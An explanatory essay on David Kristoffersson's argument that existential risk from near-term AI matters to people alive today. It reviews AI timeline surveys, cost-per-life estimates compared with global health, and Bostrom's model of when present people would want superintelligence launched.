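# David Kristoffersson's "The 'far future' is not just the far future": the argument and the responses

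## The post, its argument and its 50-year premise

David Kristoffersson posted *The 'far future' is not just the far future*, a short essay, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 January 2020. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, where money and careers do the most good. The essay is about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Effective altruists who worked on such risks, especially on AI safety, often described this as "far future" work. Kristoffersson thinks the label is misleading because the events they worry about may well happen within the lifetimes of people already born. The post drew eight comments and a modest score of 30.

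Kristoffersson was working in existential risk research when he wrote the post. From 2017 to 2021 he and Justin Shovelain ran a research collaboration on existential risk strategy. It became Convergence Analysis, a think tank that relaunched in 2024 with a team of ten to study AI scenarios and governance. Kristoffersson is its chief executive. In a comment to people struggling to find work in the field, he says he could always go back to the software industry.

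The habit he objects to has a serious argument behind it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and "strong" longtermism holds that long-run effects matter most. The usual case for it starts from the idea that the number of people who could live in the future may be vastly larger than the number alive today. Kristoffersson's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, which holds that any delay in settling space forfeits an immense number of possible lives, and that never settling it would forfeit even more. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10³⁸ lives for every century of delay. The inputs appear in the Forum's wiki entry on the subject, edited by Pablo (2023). The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Each could power 10⁴² computations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷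 per second. The stars could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at once, or 10³⁸ lives per century if each mind lives for about a century. The estimate assumes that a simulated mind counts morally as a person does.

Some people are unmoved by such numbers on principle. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those now alive. Someone who holds this view can regret the deaths in an extinction, but sees no further loss in the 10³⁸ people who never come to exist. If astronomical waste were the only reason to work on existential risk, this person would have no reason to do so. Kristoffersson's post tries to show that there is another reason, and that the field's own vocabulary had obscured it.

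### The steps and the further claims

The main argument is brief.

1. A technological transformation is likely within the next 50 years. Kristoffersson means by this a set of technology-driven events with immense impact on humanity; the arrival of human-level AI is the only one for which he gives dates.
2. The transformation will bring flourishing, existential catastrophe or some other large change.
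3. Most people now alive, along with their children and grandchildren, will be there for it, and it would affect them drastically.
4. Reducing existential risk and handling the transformation are therefore near-term concerns as well as long-term ones.

Step 2 can hardly be false, since "some other large change" covers whatever the other two outcomes leave out. The argument depends mainly on the timing in step 1 and the lifespans in step 3, and Kristoffersson gives each a footnote. The words "as well as" in the conclusion show that he is adding to the arguments about future lives, which he calls "very important", and not asking anyone to give them up.

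He also makes several other claims that can be judged separately. One is that nobody needs astronomical waste to justify the work. Another is that the "vast majority" of existential risk reduction rests on the prospect of a transformation within 50 years. This second claim is about what other people in the field believe, and his only evidence for it is his own acquaintance with them. It is also in slight tension with his complaint that the same people keep justifying their work by the far future. Both can be true only if their public justification no longer matches their working assumption, which is possible and seems to be what he thinks.

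Kristoffersson also holds that the distinction between present and future people "mostly doesn't seem to be decision-relevant" if a transformation is likely within 50 years, because anyone who cares about either group will want it to go well. This is the post's most ambitious claim and its least defended. Bostrom, whom he quotes to support the argument from present people's interests, thought that the two groups' interests could conflict over how fast technology should advance.

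Then there is a guess about psychology. Talk of the "far future", Kristoffersson suspects, makes people dwell on how hard it is to imagine affecting anything so distant. He hedges this heavily and cites nothing for it, though it is the one claim here that would survive if his dates turned out wrong. From all this he draws a rule of usage: keep "far future" for work that will almost only affect events more than 50 years away. (He offers "future" work as a substitute, without much conviction.)

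The exception in that rule is a real concession, because it means the argument gives present people no stake in risks that do not mature within 50 years. Ramiro, one of the commenters, said that some risks stay low for the next two generations, and that people neglect them in favour of welfare, inequality and other present troubles. Ramiro then asked whether cooperation between generations works like a pension scheme, in which each generation supports the last because it expects the next to do the same. If it does, and people can foresee a generation that will not contribute, the one before it has less reason to contribute, and so on back to those alive today. Even late risks would then matter to present people. Nobody in the thread answered the question.

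### The footnotes on timing

Kristoffersson bases the 50-year figure mainly on a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. He reports its result as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, in the median estimate of AI experts, and the figure is correct. In January and February 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website when computers would match or beat an ordinary person in most professions (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). The AI experts' median answers were 2035 for a 10% chance, 2061 for 50% and 2109 for 90%. For a 50% chance, the roboticists' median answer was 2065 and the website readers' was 2039.

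The 2061 date is less precise than it looks. Respondents chose from a list of 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh got 2061 by interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2075. Even odds by 2061 also make a transformation only weakly "likely" by 2070, when Kristoffersson's 50 years run out. A straight line between the experts' 50% and 90% dates gives a probability of about 57% by 2070, which leaves about a 43% chance that the transformation comes later or never.

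On the other hand, Kristoffersson had picked a survey with cautious forecasts. Walsh designed it partly as a corrective to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, in which 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what people can do. Walsh suspected that AGI researchers leaned towards early dates, so he sought experts without a particular interest in AGI. The median date for even odds in Müller and Bostrom's survey had been 2040.

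The footnote does not fully support the sentence's claim that belief in a transformation within 50 years is widespread *in the existential risk community*. Walsh did not survey that community, and Kristoffersson says he knows of no survey that did. He relies on his own assessment that its members think much as the AI experts do, and that people in AI safety expect a transformation sooner. As an example of these earlier expectations, he quotes Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who put the chance of "human labor being obsolete" within 20 years at around 35%.

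Christiano did say this in an interview, and he placed himself in the middle of the range among people who think about the question a lot. The quotation omits that he also gave 15% for 10 years, called his view "incredibly aggressive" compared with the world at large, felt very uncertain about the numbers, and did not think he had done the kind of analysis that should lead others to defer to him. His milestone, a world in which human labour is obsolete, is also well beyond Walsh's, in which computers can match a typical worker in most professions. Interpolating the forecasts of Walsh's experts gives 15% to 20% by the end of the 2030s. Christiano was about twice as confident of a more drastic event, so his estimate is fair evidence that AI safety researchers expected things sooner, though he is only one person.

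In the lifespan footnote, Kristoffersson gives the world's median age as 29.6 years and world life expectancy at birth as 72.2, and concludes that the average living person will still be alive in 40 years. The difference, which he leaves the reader to work out, is 42.6 years. That takes the median person of January 2020 to about 2062, one year past Walsh's median date. For them to reach 2070, when they would be nearly 80, life expectancy would have to rise towards Canada's 82, as he expects it to in the next few decades, or they would need the slightly longer life expectancy of people who have already survived childhood, which the figure at birth leaves out. He also mentions anti-ageing drugs as a possibility, but his argument does not depend on them. The shortfall weakens step 3 only slightly, because the argument applies to anyone alive when the transformation comes, and most of the window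 falls within most people's lives.

### From 50 years to 10

Kristoffersson has since said that he chose 50 years as a conservative time frame and that it was never his own estimate. In a comment of 23 May 2025, written in a dispute over whether prioritising existential risk requires longtermism, he explained that he might have said 20 to 30 years in 2020 and might say 10 in 2025. The post itself does not call the figure conservative, but the explanation fits it well enough, because a claim about what a whole community believes has to include the members who expect a transformation later, and anyone who expects one in 25 years also expects one within 50. In Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, staff at his organisation wrote that AGI or a comparably transformative AI "may be likely to arrive within 5 years".

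Surveys of experts have moved less. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gave an aggregate date of 2059 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, compared with 2061 in the group's 2016 survey. A 2023 follow-up with 2,778 researchers brought the date forward to 2047, according to the review of the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, about AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the experts' median as 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2047 for the superforecasters. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo,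 Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

These forecasters were not predicting the same thing, so the dates mean little without the milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh, AI experts, 2017 | Computers can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Unaided AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2059 |
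| Follow-up survey, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median, 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2028 |

Every date in the table falls before 2070. Kokotajlo's date is not directly comparable to the others because it is for an automated coder, which is narrower than human-level AI. But a system that could take over the programming at an AI company might quickly lead to human-level AI.

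The best survey evidence against the premise comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but they gave even odds of every *occupation* becoming fully automatable only by 2116, far outside Kristoffersson's 50-year window. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the experts' lack of any track record on this question.

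Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This suggests that the panel's dates are more likely too late than too early, although 18 months is a short record and forecasters who underestimate progress on the next benchmark may not be underestimating progress by 2050. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and by November Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was reporting that some experts thought superintelligent AI possible within a year. One of the boldest predictions, "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report* for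 2026, cannot be scored because, as Lee points out, the report does not define AGI.

Most of this disagreement doesn't matter for Kristoffersson's argument, because the median person alive in 2020 will probably live to see the date whether it is 2028 or 2050. The 50-year premise looks more likely to hold in 2026 than it did when he wrote the post.

### Timing and danger

None of these dates gives a probability of catastrophe. The chance that a technological transformation destroys humanity's prospects within 50 years is the chance that it comes in that time, multiplied by the chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does come. Kristoffersson's footnotes address only the first of these. Walsh's experts imply a 57% chance that the transformation comes by 2070. At that figure, the risk over the window is about 0.6% if one transformation in a hundred goes catastrophically wrong, and nearly 6%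 if one in ten does. News about timing since 2020 could at most have raised the 57% to 100%, which would less than double the estimated risk, while a person's view of how dangerous the transformation is can change the estimate tenfold or more.

The post doesn't estimate that danger or argue that it is large. Step 2 presents catastrophe and flourishing as possible outcomes without saying how likely either is. The surveys show that researchers can shorten their timelines and still be optimistic. In 2023, 68% of them thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, while expecting it 13 years sooner than the previous year's respondents had. Walsh was even reassured by the date that Kristoffersson uses to convey urgency. He reasoned that if human-level machines were decades further off than the public feared, society might have more time to prepare.

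Christiano estimated the danger separately from the date. He thought a catastrophe could become irreversible a year or two before human labour was obsolete, which would bring the danger slightly closer than his 20-year figure implies. When asked how hard it would be to build AI that does what its makers want, he said that nobody knew yet, and that he worked on the problem because it was plausibly hard, though he was not confident that it was.

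## Whether present lives alone make existential risk a priority

A catastrophe that could kill everyone alive gives everyone alive a reason to prevent it. Whether preventing it should come before other good causes also depends on how far the next dollar lowers the risk and on what else that dollar could buy. Within a day of Kristoffersson's post, MichaelStJules commented that, for someone who counts only present people, existential risk work has a much weaker case than global health work, which has far more robust evidence of cost-effectiveness.

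Denkenberger, who co-founded a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, replied that two analyses put the expected cost of saving a present life below that of global health, both for AGI safety and for "alternative foods", which people could eat if a nuclear winter or abrupt climate change ruined harvests. The estimates were uncertain by orders of magnitude but hardly overlapped with those for global health, so Denkenberger thought the result fairly robust. MichaelStJules answered that a robust estimate relies less on subjective judgement. A sceptic could think the catastrophes much less probable, or doubt that more work would prevent them. The charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends leave less room for doubt because randomised trials support them, though a result from one place may not hold in another.

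MichaelStJules has the stronger argument in this exchange. Two ranges that hardly overlap show that the modeller was confident, but they do little to settle the question unless the modeller has already accounted for a sceptic's objections.

Another commenter, MichaelA, cited a middle position from Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). Lewis estimated that existential risk work saves a year of a present person's life for a little under $10,000. He judged this less cost-effective than the best global health work but more cost-effective than the last dollars rich countries spend on healthcare.

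### How the estimates work

Lewis first estimated how many years of life a sudden extinction would take from the people alive in 2018. The 7.6 billion people then alive had a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year. He also assumed that spending a billion dollars a year would reduce that risk by a relative 1%, a figure he borrowed from a study of biosecurity. One year's spending would save about 330,000 expected years of life. His model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

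A billion dollars divided by 330,000 is about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because Lewis used ranges for his inputs and averaged the resulting costs, so cases where the money achieved almost nothing pulled the average up. For a donor who wants the most expected years of life per dollar, $3,000 is the relevant figure. A GiveWell charity ranks higher on either figure. If it saves a life for $4,500, and the life has 30 healthy years left, each year costs $150.

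Lewis thought his inputs were cautious by effective altruists' standards, and several of his readers agreed. One proposed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and supposed that a billion dollars of safety research would cut that risk to 9.9%, which works out at $125 per present life saved. Another had built a similar model at the Centre for Effective Altruism and got £2 per year of healthy life, assuming that 10,000 researchers could lower existential risk from 7% to 6% in ten years for £5 billion. The modeller now thought the answer was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, and admitted that the estimate of how much research reduces the risk was "just pulled from the air".

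Denkenberger's published work has the same weakness in its AI estimates. In a 2017 version, AI safety cost an estimated $5 to $900 per present life saved in expectation, compared with $900 to $7,000 for global health. Denkenberger took the AI part from another group's model, in which AI had about a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The estimates for alternative foods are better supported, because harvest failures have happened before. They are based on a chance of about 1% a year that a volcanic eruption, regional war or similar shock destroys a tenth of the world's food production, which would be expected to kill about 500 million people. Planning and research costing tens of millions of dollars would then save lives for at most $400 each.

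All these people multiplied the same three quantities: how many people are at risk, how likely the catastrophe is, and what fraction of the risk a given amount of money removes. They knew the number of people and could at least argue about the likelihood, but they had almost no evidence for the fraction, which affects the answer as much as either of the others.

### Lifland's comparison

Essays by Scott Alexander and Neel Nanda popularized the claim that existential risk would be a priority even if future people did not count. Eli Lifland, now a forecaster on the AI Futures Project's timelines, tested this claim in 2022. He found it suspicious that two such different moral views recommended the same work. His rough figures for the cost of saving one present life, or the equivalent in animal welfare, are now mostly of historical interest, but they show which parts of the estimate are difficult.

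| Work | Cost per life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | A proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion cuts a 10% risk by a hundredth of itself |
| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | About a hundredth of the cost implied by a published estimate |
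| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion cuts a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths by a hundredth of itself |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

The AI figure comes from ($100 million × 30) / (8 billion × 1% × 10%). The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated some years earlier that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. It was unclear how long the spending would have to last, so Lifland assumed 30 years. It was also unclear whether the 1% meant one percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. He assumed the latter, which makes the work ten times as expensive. The 10% risk was the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate.

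Lifland concluded that, counting only present lives, existential risk work was about as cost-effective as the alternatives, to within a factor of 10 to 100. Strongly preferring it might therefore require caring about future people. Readers then found reasons to think this estimate was too favorable to existential risk work.

A commenter from 80,000 Hours argued that the first billion dollars would do far more than later billions, and that donors could expect returns 10 to 100 times lower once the field had spent tens of billions. That would raise the AI estimate from $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, which is mostly worse than global health. An estimate for the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, falls in the same range, at $200 trillion to avert one whole existential catastrophe, or $25,000 for each of 8 billion people.

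Another reader noticed that the $125 per life in the top row of the table was a price that Linch, the fund's proposer, considered worth paying, not an estimate of what saving a life would cost. Linch replied that the figure might still be roughly right, but that much of it came from an afternoon's thinking.

One substantial correction went in the other direction, because much of the work also helps against disasters that fall short of extinction, as research on vaccine platforms did in the COVID-19 pandemic. One of Lewis's readers guessed that this could raise the work's value tenfold. That is plausible for pandemics, but the increase would be smaller for AI safety if an AI catastrophe tends to kill either everyone or almost no one.

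### Ageing

Lifland's table also counts a death in 30 years the same as a death today. Present people will be older by then, and many will have died of something else, so a later catastrophe takes fewer years of life from them. Lewis saw this problem and limited his model to a single year's risk.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that the ages of everyone alive are spread evenly from 0 to 80, and that everyone dies at 80. If a catastrophe happens in *t* years, people who are now over 80 − *t* lose nothing, because they will already be dead. A newborn loses 80 − *t* years, and people in between lose fewer. The average loss across everyone alive today is (80 − *t*)² / 160 years. That is 40 years if the catastrophe happens today, 30.6 if it happens in 10 years, 22.5 in 20 years and 5.6 in 50. The real population is younger than this, so the true decline is somewhat gentler.

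Kristoffersson's later move from a 50-year time frame to a 10-year one strengthens his argument by making the loss to present people more than five times as large. But even a catastrophe today would cause them only about seven times as much loss as one in 50 years, while the estimates of what a dollar achieves differ by a much larger factor.

Some person-affecting views avoid the decline by counting everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people not yet born. Carl Shulman, a researcher, objected in a comment on Lewis's post that small changes in what people do now alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so hardly any particular person in the next century will exist whatever we do. Bostrom (2026) argues that because present people are ageing, they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner.

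### The 2025 dispute

The question came up again in March 2025, in response to *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. In it, Bowerman (2025) announced that the organisation would put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of AGI, which it thought plausible by 2030. The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full-time and is mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, was disappointed. One reason zdgroff gave was that, from the standpoint of choosing among altruistic causes, "existential risk seems to require longtermism, including potentially fanatical views". For this, zdgroff cited the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the research group Rethink Priorities.

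"Fanatical" is a technical term here for being willing to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways of giving away $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending it on existential risk would slightly increase the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To set a lower limit on that increase, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the probability of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the probability by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

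The existential risk grant has so small a chance of making any difference that it can be the better choice only if the future is extremely valuable. Tarsney finds that it is the better choice for someone who simply maximises expected value, because even slight confidence that a long-lasting civilisation will spread among the stars is enough. But most of the grant's advantage may then come from a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about a case that depends on such a small probability.

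The worry is a good one about longtermism, but it bears less directly on present lives, because Tarsney leaves them out. In his example, existential risk work has no benefits before the year 3022. If we include present people and suppose that the whole reduction in risk falls within their lifetimes, his lower limit implies a cost of about $6 billion per life. Tarsney also mentions a more optimistic estimate, under which $1 million cuts the risk by one part in 10 million. That implies $1,250 per life, which is less than GiveWell's cost per life saved, even without counting future people who might settle space. A chance of one in 10 million is still small, but the payoff is 8 billion present lives and doesn't depend on simulated minds.

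Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* opened a series of reports on whether maximising expected value puts existential risk ahead of everything else. The answer depends heavily on a hypothesis that Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* calls the "time of perils", which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably succumb to a later danger even if it survives this century's, so surviving this century secures much less of the future. One report therefore counted only the next few generations. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series, that report found that existential risk work may not be orders of magnitude better than the best options elsewhere, especially for people who do not simply maximise expected value. This only partly supports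 zdgroff, since existential risk work could still be somewhat better than those options.

Kristoffersson called zdgroff's claim "clearly incorrect" and the word "fanatical" uncharitable. He wrote that prioritising existential risk "merely requires thinking the risk of existential catastrophe is close enough in time", and quoted his 2020 post in support. "Merely" is wrong, because someone could expect a transformation within ten years and still put malaria first if they think the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or that more money would not lower it. Kristoffersson is right that a near and serious danger can justify a lot of work without longtermism, but he didn't compare that work with anything else.

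In the comment thread, MichaelDickens thought that caring about existential risk did not require longtermism but that making it the *top* priority probably did, because work against factory farming, and probably GiveWell's charities, looked much more cost-effective in the near term. Greg Colbourn countered that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost no more than a few billion dollars for each extra year it bought, or about $1 per year of healthy life. That is true if the campaign is certain to work and everyone would otherwise die. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten and the chance that the money makes the difference is one in a hundred, the cost is $1,000 per year of healthy life, several times that of GiveWell's charities. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanaticism, though doing so might require caring somewhat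 about future beings.

### Factory farming

In another comment, Kristoffersson disputes the claim about animals. He argues that factory farming work beats existential risk work only if animals have a moral weight "not too far from that of humans" and the suffering on farms matters more than improving the chances that humanity, and life in general, survives.

He is right that many people reject one or both assumptions, but the comparison doesn't need the first, because a dollar can affect so many chickens that each can count for very little. Lifland's $450 figure for animal welfare came from an estimate that weighted animals by their number of neurons, which puts a chicken far below a human, and animal welfare still came out ten times better than GiveWell. A donor also doesn't have to rank all the suffering on farms against the survival of life, because they decide only where the next dollar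 goes. Kristoffersson's appeal to the survival of life in general also goes beyond the interests of people now alive.

A strict concern for present beings allows him a different reply, which he doesn't use. Farmed chickens live from about 40 days to two years, so welfare reforms mostly benefit birds that have not yet hatched. If only those alive today count, most of the reforms' value disappears, along with the value of future people.

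### What governments would pay

Before Kristoffersson joined the 2025 dispute, Robi Rahman had objected, citing Scott Alexander's essay, that longtermism isn't needed to motivate work on existential risk. zdgroff replied with a distinction that removes much of the disagreement. zdgroff agreed that nobody needs longtermism to think existential risk work more valuable than "the marginal public dollar", meaning whatever a government would otherwise do with its money. But longtermism is needed, on zdgroff's account, to argue that existential risk work is more valuable than the best work in global health and animal welfare.

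In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the standard cost-benefit analysis officials already apply to other policies is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, so governments do not need the longtermist argument. They think that argument is too demanding for a democracy to use, because it implies that people should reduce existential risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

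US agencies apply a very different standard from a donor's, routinely valuing an American life at $10 million or more when they set safety rules. Lewis's mean of $9,200 per year of life comes to about $300,000 for each person saved, which is roughly 66 times GiveWell's cost per life saved but far below the agencies' figure. Even if the government counted only Americans, who were about 4% of the people in his model, it would pay about $7 million for each American saved, still less than $10 million.

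One can therefore consistently think that a government should spend more on existential risk and that a donor who counts only present people should not. The commenter from 80,000 Hours who raised diminishing returns against Lifland thought it was probably wrong to tell such donors to give to existential risk, but he also thought the US government should spend more on it even if it only wanted to protect its own citizens.

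## Whether counting future people changes what to do

Kristoffersson was mainly addressing people who had already chosen to work on existential risk. He thought that if a transformation is near, whether they count future people would mostly not affect what they should do. It can still affect which cause someone chooses, as when a donor gives to malaria charities because they think only present people count.

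### The case for agreement

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a Forum post from 2021, offers ten arguments, which its writer calls weak, for expecting longtermists and everyone else to choose the same work. In one thought experiment, a planner makes the best possible plan for the next trillion years, then for the next hundred billion, and keeps shortening the period. The plan probably stays the same through many of these steps, and a hundred-year plan might not look very different from the first one. Another argument is that planners rarely go into detail beyond 10 to 25 years, so the practical way to look after anything later is to leave the people of that time in a strong position. Someone who cares only about people now alive would want this too, since most of those people's remaining years also lie beyond the planning period.

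The post also uses Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 600 a year, which is 32 times the post's figure for the yearly chance of dying from malaria. A reader pointed out that Ord's estimate includes collapses from which civilization never recovers, so not all of that risk is a risk of death. But even half of it would be a serious danger to people alive today.

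The obvious reply is that this agreement is too convenient. Gregory Lewis, whose cost estimates appeared earlier, coined the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence" for cases where someone claims that the best way to achieve one goal is also the best way to achieve a quite different one. Often the person already favoured the action and went looking for a second reason. The convergence post is meant only to show that agreement would not be suspicious, and it acknowledges that the case "does still feel a bit contrived" and that someone could compile a similar list of arguments for divergence. The post lists economic growth as good for both the near and the long term, but one commenter expected growth to speed up AI capabilities more than AI safety. The planning argument also has a gap, because two people can both plan 25 years ahead and still disagree about how much risk to run in that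 time.

The post is more convincing where it says that the answer may depend on a person's job. A policymaker should probably improve the institutions within reach whether or not future people count, but a programmer choosing between AI safety research and earning money to donate might need to know whether they do.

Kristoffersson's claim also has support from critics of longtermism. In *What we owe (to) the present* (2024), Lundgren and Kudlek doubt that the far future ever makes a difference to a moral decision. According to the Forum summary *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, they argue that nobody had to consider the far future to see that abolishing slavery was right, and that the next few generations are reason enough to treat existential risk as urgent. Lundgren later explained that they don't deny that actions can be good for the far future, only that people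 need to think about the far future to know those actions are good.

That is true of both examples, but people can know that something is good without knowing how much to give up for it. Lundgren and Kudlek's main objection to strong longtermism is that it would permit harming present people for the sake of the far future. That could happen only if it sometimes recommended a different action than concern for present people alone would. A counterexample to Kristoffersson's claim would be a gamble from which present people stand to gain but which future people would want them to refuse.

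### How fast to build superintelligence

Bostrom described such a decision in "Astronomical Waste", the 2003 essay that Kristoffersson quotes. In the quoted passage, he says that someone who counts only existing people should still want to avoid existential catastrophe, because it would cut those people's lives short and, more importantly, end their chance of enjoying the benefits of settling space. Bostrom then adds, in a part Kristoffersson doesn't quote, that this person must also want existing people to live long enough to enjoy those benefits, which is a reason to want technology to advance quickly. When speed conflicts with safety, they have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction. Someone who counts all possible future lives equally should always choose safety. Bostrom reckoned that, for them, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay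 of more than ten million years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what present people's interests imply for AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

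(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is high because the assumed gain is large. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be about 67%.

The real choice is not between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In his basic timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while one in 40 present people dies. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly fall in risk no longer makes up for those deaths. His solution implies that present people should launch once the risk has fallen to

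(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling.

Someone who counts all future generations can use the same formula, but with humanity's yearly chance of extinction from causes other than superintelligence in place of an individual's death rate. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses 0.1% as an example. The table compares the two views when the risk from superintelligence starts at 50%. The figures for all generations assume that humanity is safe after a successful launch and that a good future is worth about as much if it starts a century later.

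| Yearly fall in risk | Wait, present people only | Risk at launch | Wait, all generations | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 64 years | 2% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 38 years | 1% |

In the top row, safety improves so slowly that most present people would die before waiting helped them much, so their best choice is to take the gamble immediately. Future generations would want them to wait 170 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. The gap is also wide at lower risks. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, present people should wait about eight months and a longtermist about 29 years.

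Whether to delay a transformative technology is a clear exception to Kristoffersson's claim, especially if the technology could arrive soon. People alive today lose little from delaying a technology they would never have lived to use, but they lose a great deal from delaying one that could arrive in ten years. His claim still holds for people doing safety research, because faster progress on safety helps both present and future people, but it does not hold for people deciding whether to campaign for a pause.

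In Bostrom's more elaborate models, present people also have a reason to pause, but only briefly. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. They would solve the easiest problems within a year or so, and the gains from waiting would then shrink. In many of his scenarios, the best policy for present people is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A longtermist could welcome the pause and want it to last much longer.

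The table probably overstates how long a delay longtermists should seek. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful countries, or computing power could pile up so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which longtermists would consider especially bad because it might forfeit most of what humanity could achieve.

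*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* takes this doubt further, arguing that only short-term consequences are reliably predictable, so people should judge the speed of AI development by its effects on those alive today, as they would judge almost any other policy. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of what a pause would do to politics in a thousand years, but a weaker reason to ignore future generations when the danger is extinction. Anyone who can estimate the chance that everyone dies this century already knows that, if it happened, there would be no later generations.

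### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom does not present this as his full view of when to build superintelligence. He opened the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a note that it leaves out other important factors, and he said he would not argue that its person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks the stance may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share influence over a decision, so he considers its implications worth working out. Some readers thought the paper's rhetoric went further than this. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and one critic complained that the analysis left out the patient's own wishes.

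Many people alive today want their children to do well and humanity to continue, even after their own deaths. Bostrom agreed, and thought that concern for children, which favours waiting, and concern for ageing parents, which favours speed, might roughly cancel out. He left the wish for humanity's survival for a possible later analysis. A critic argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments are still closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible people equally.

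He is probably right about governments, but even a modest concern for later generations changes his results a lot. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the middle row of the table, that assumption would lengthen the wait from 9 years to 22 and cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

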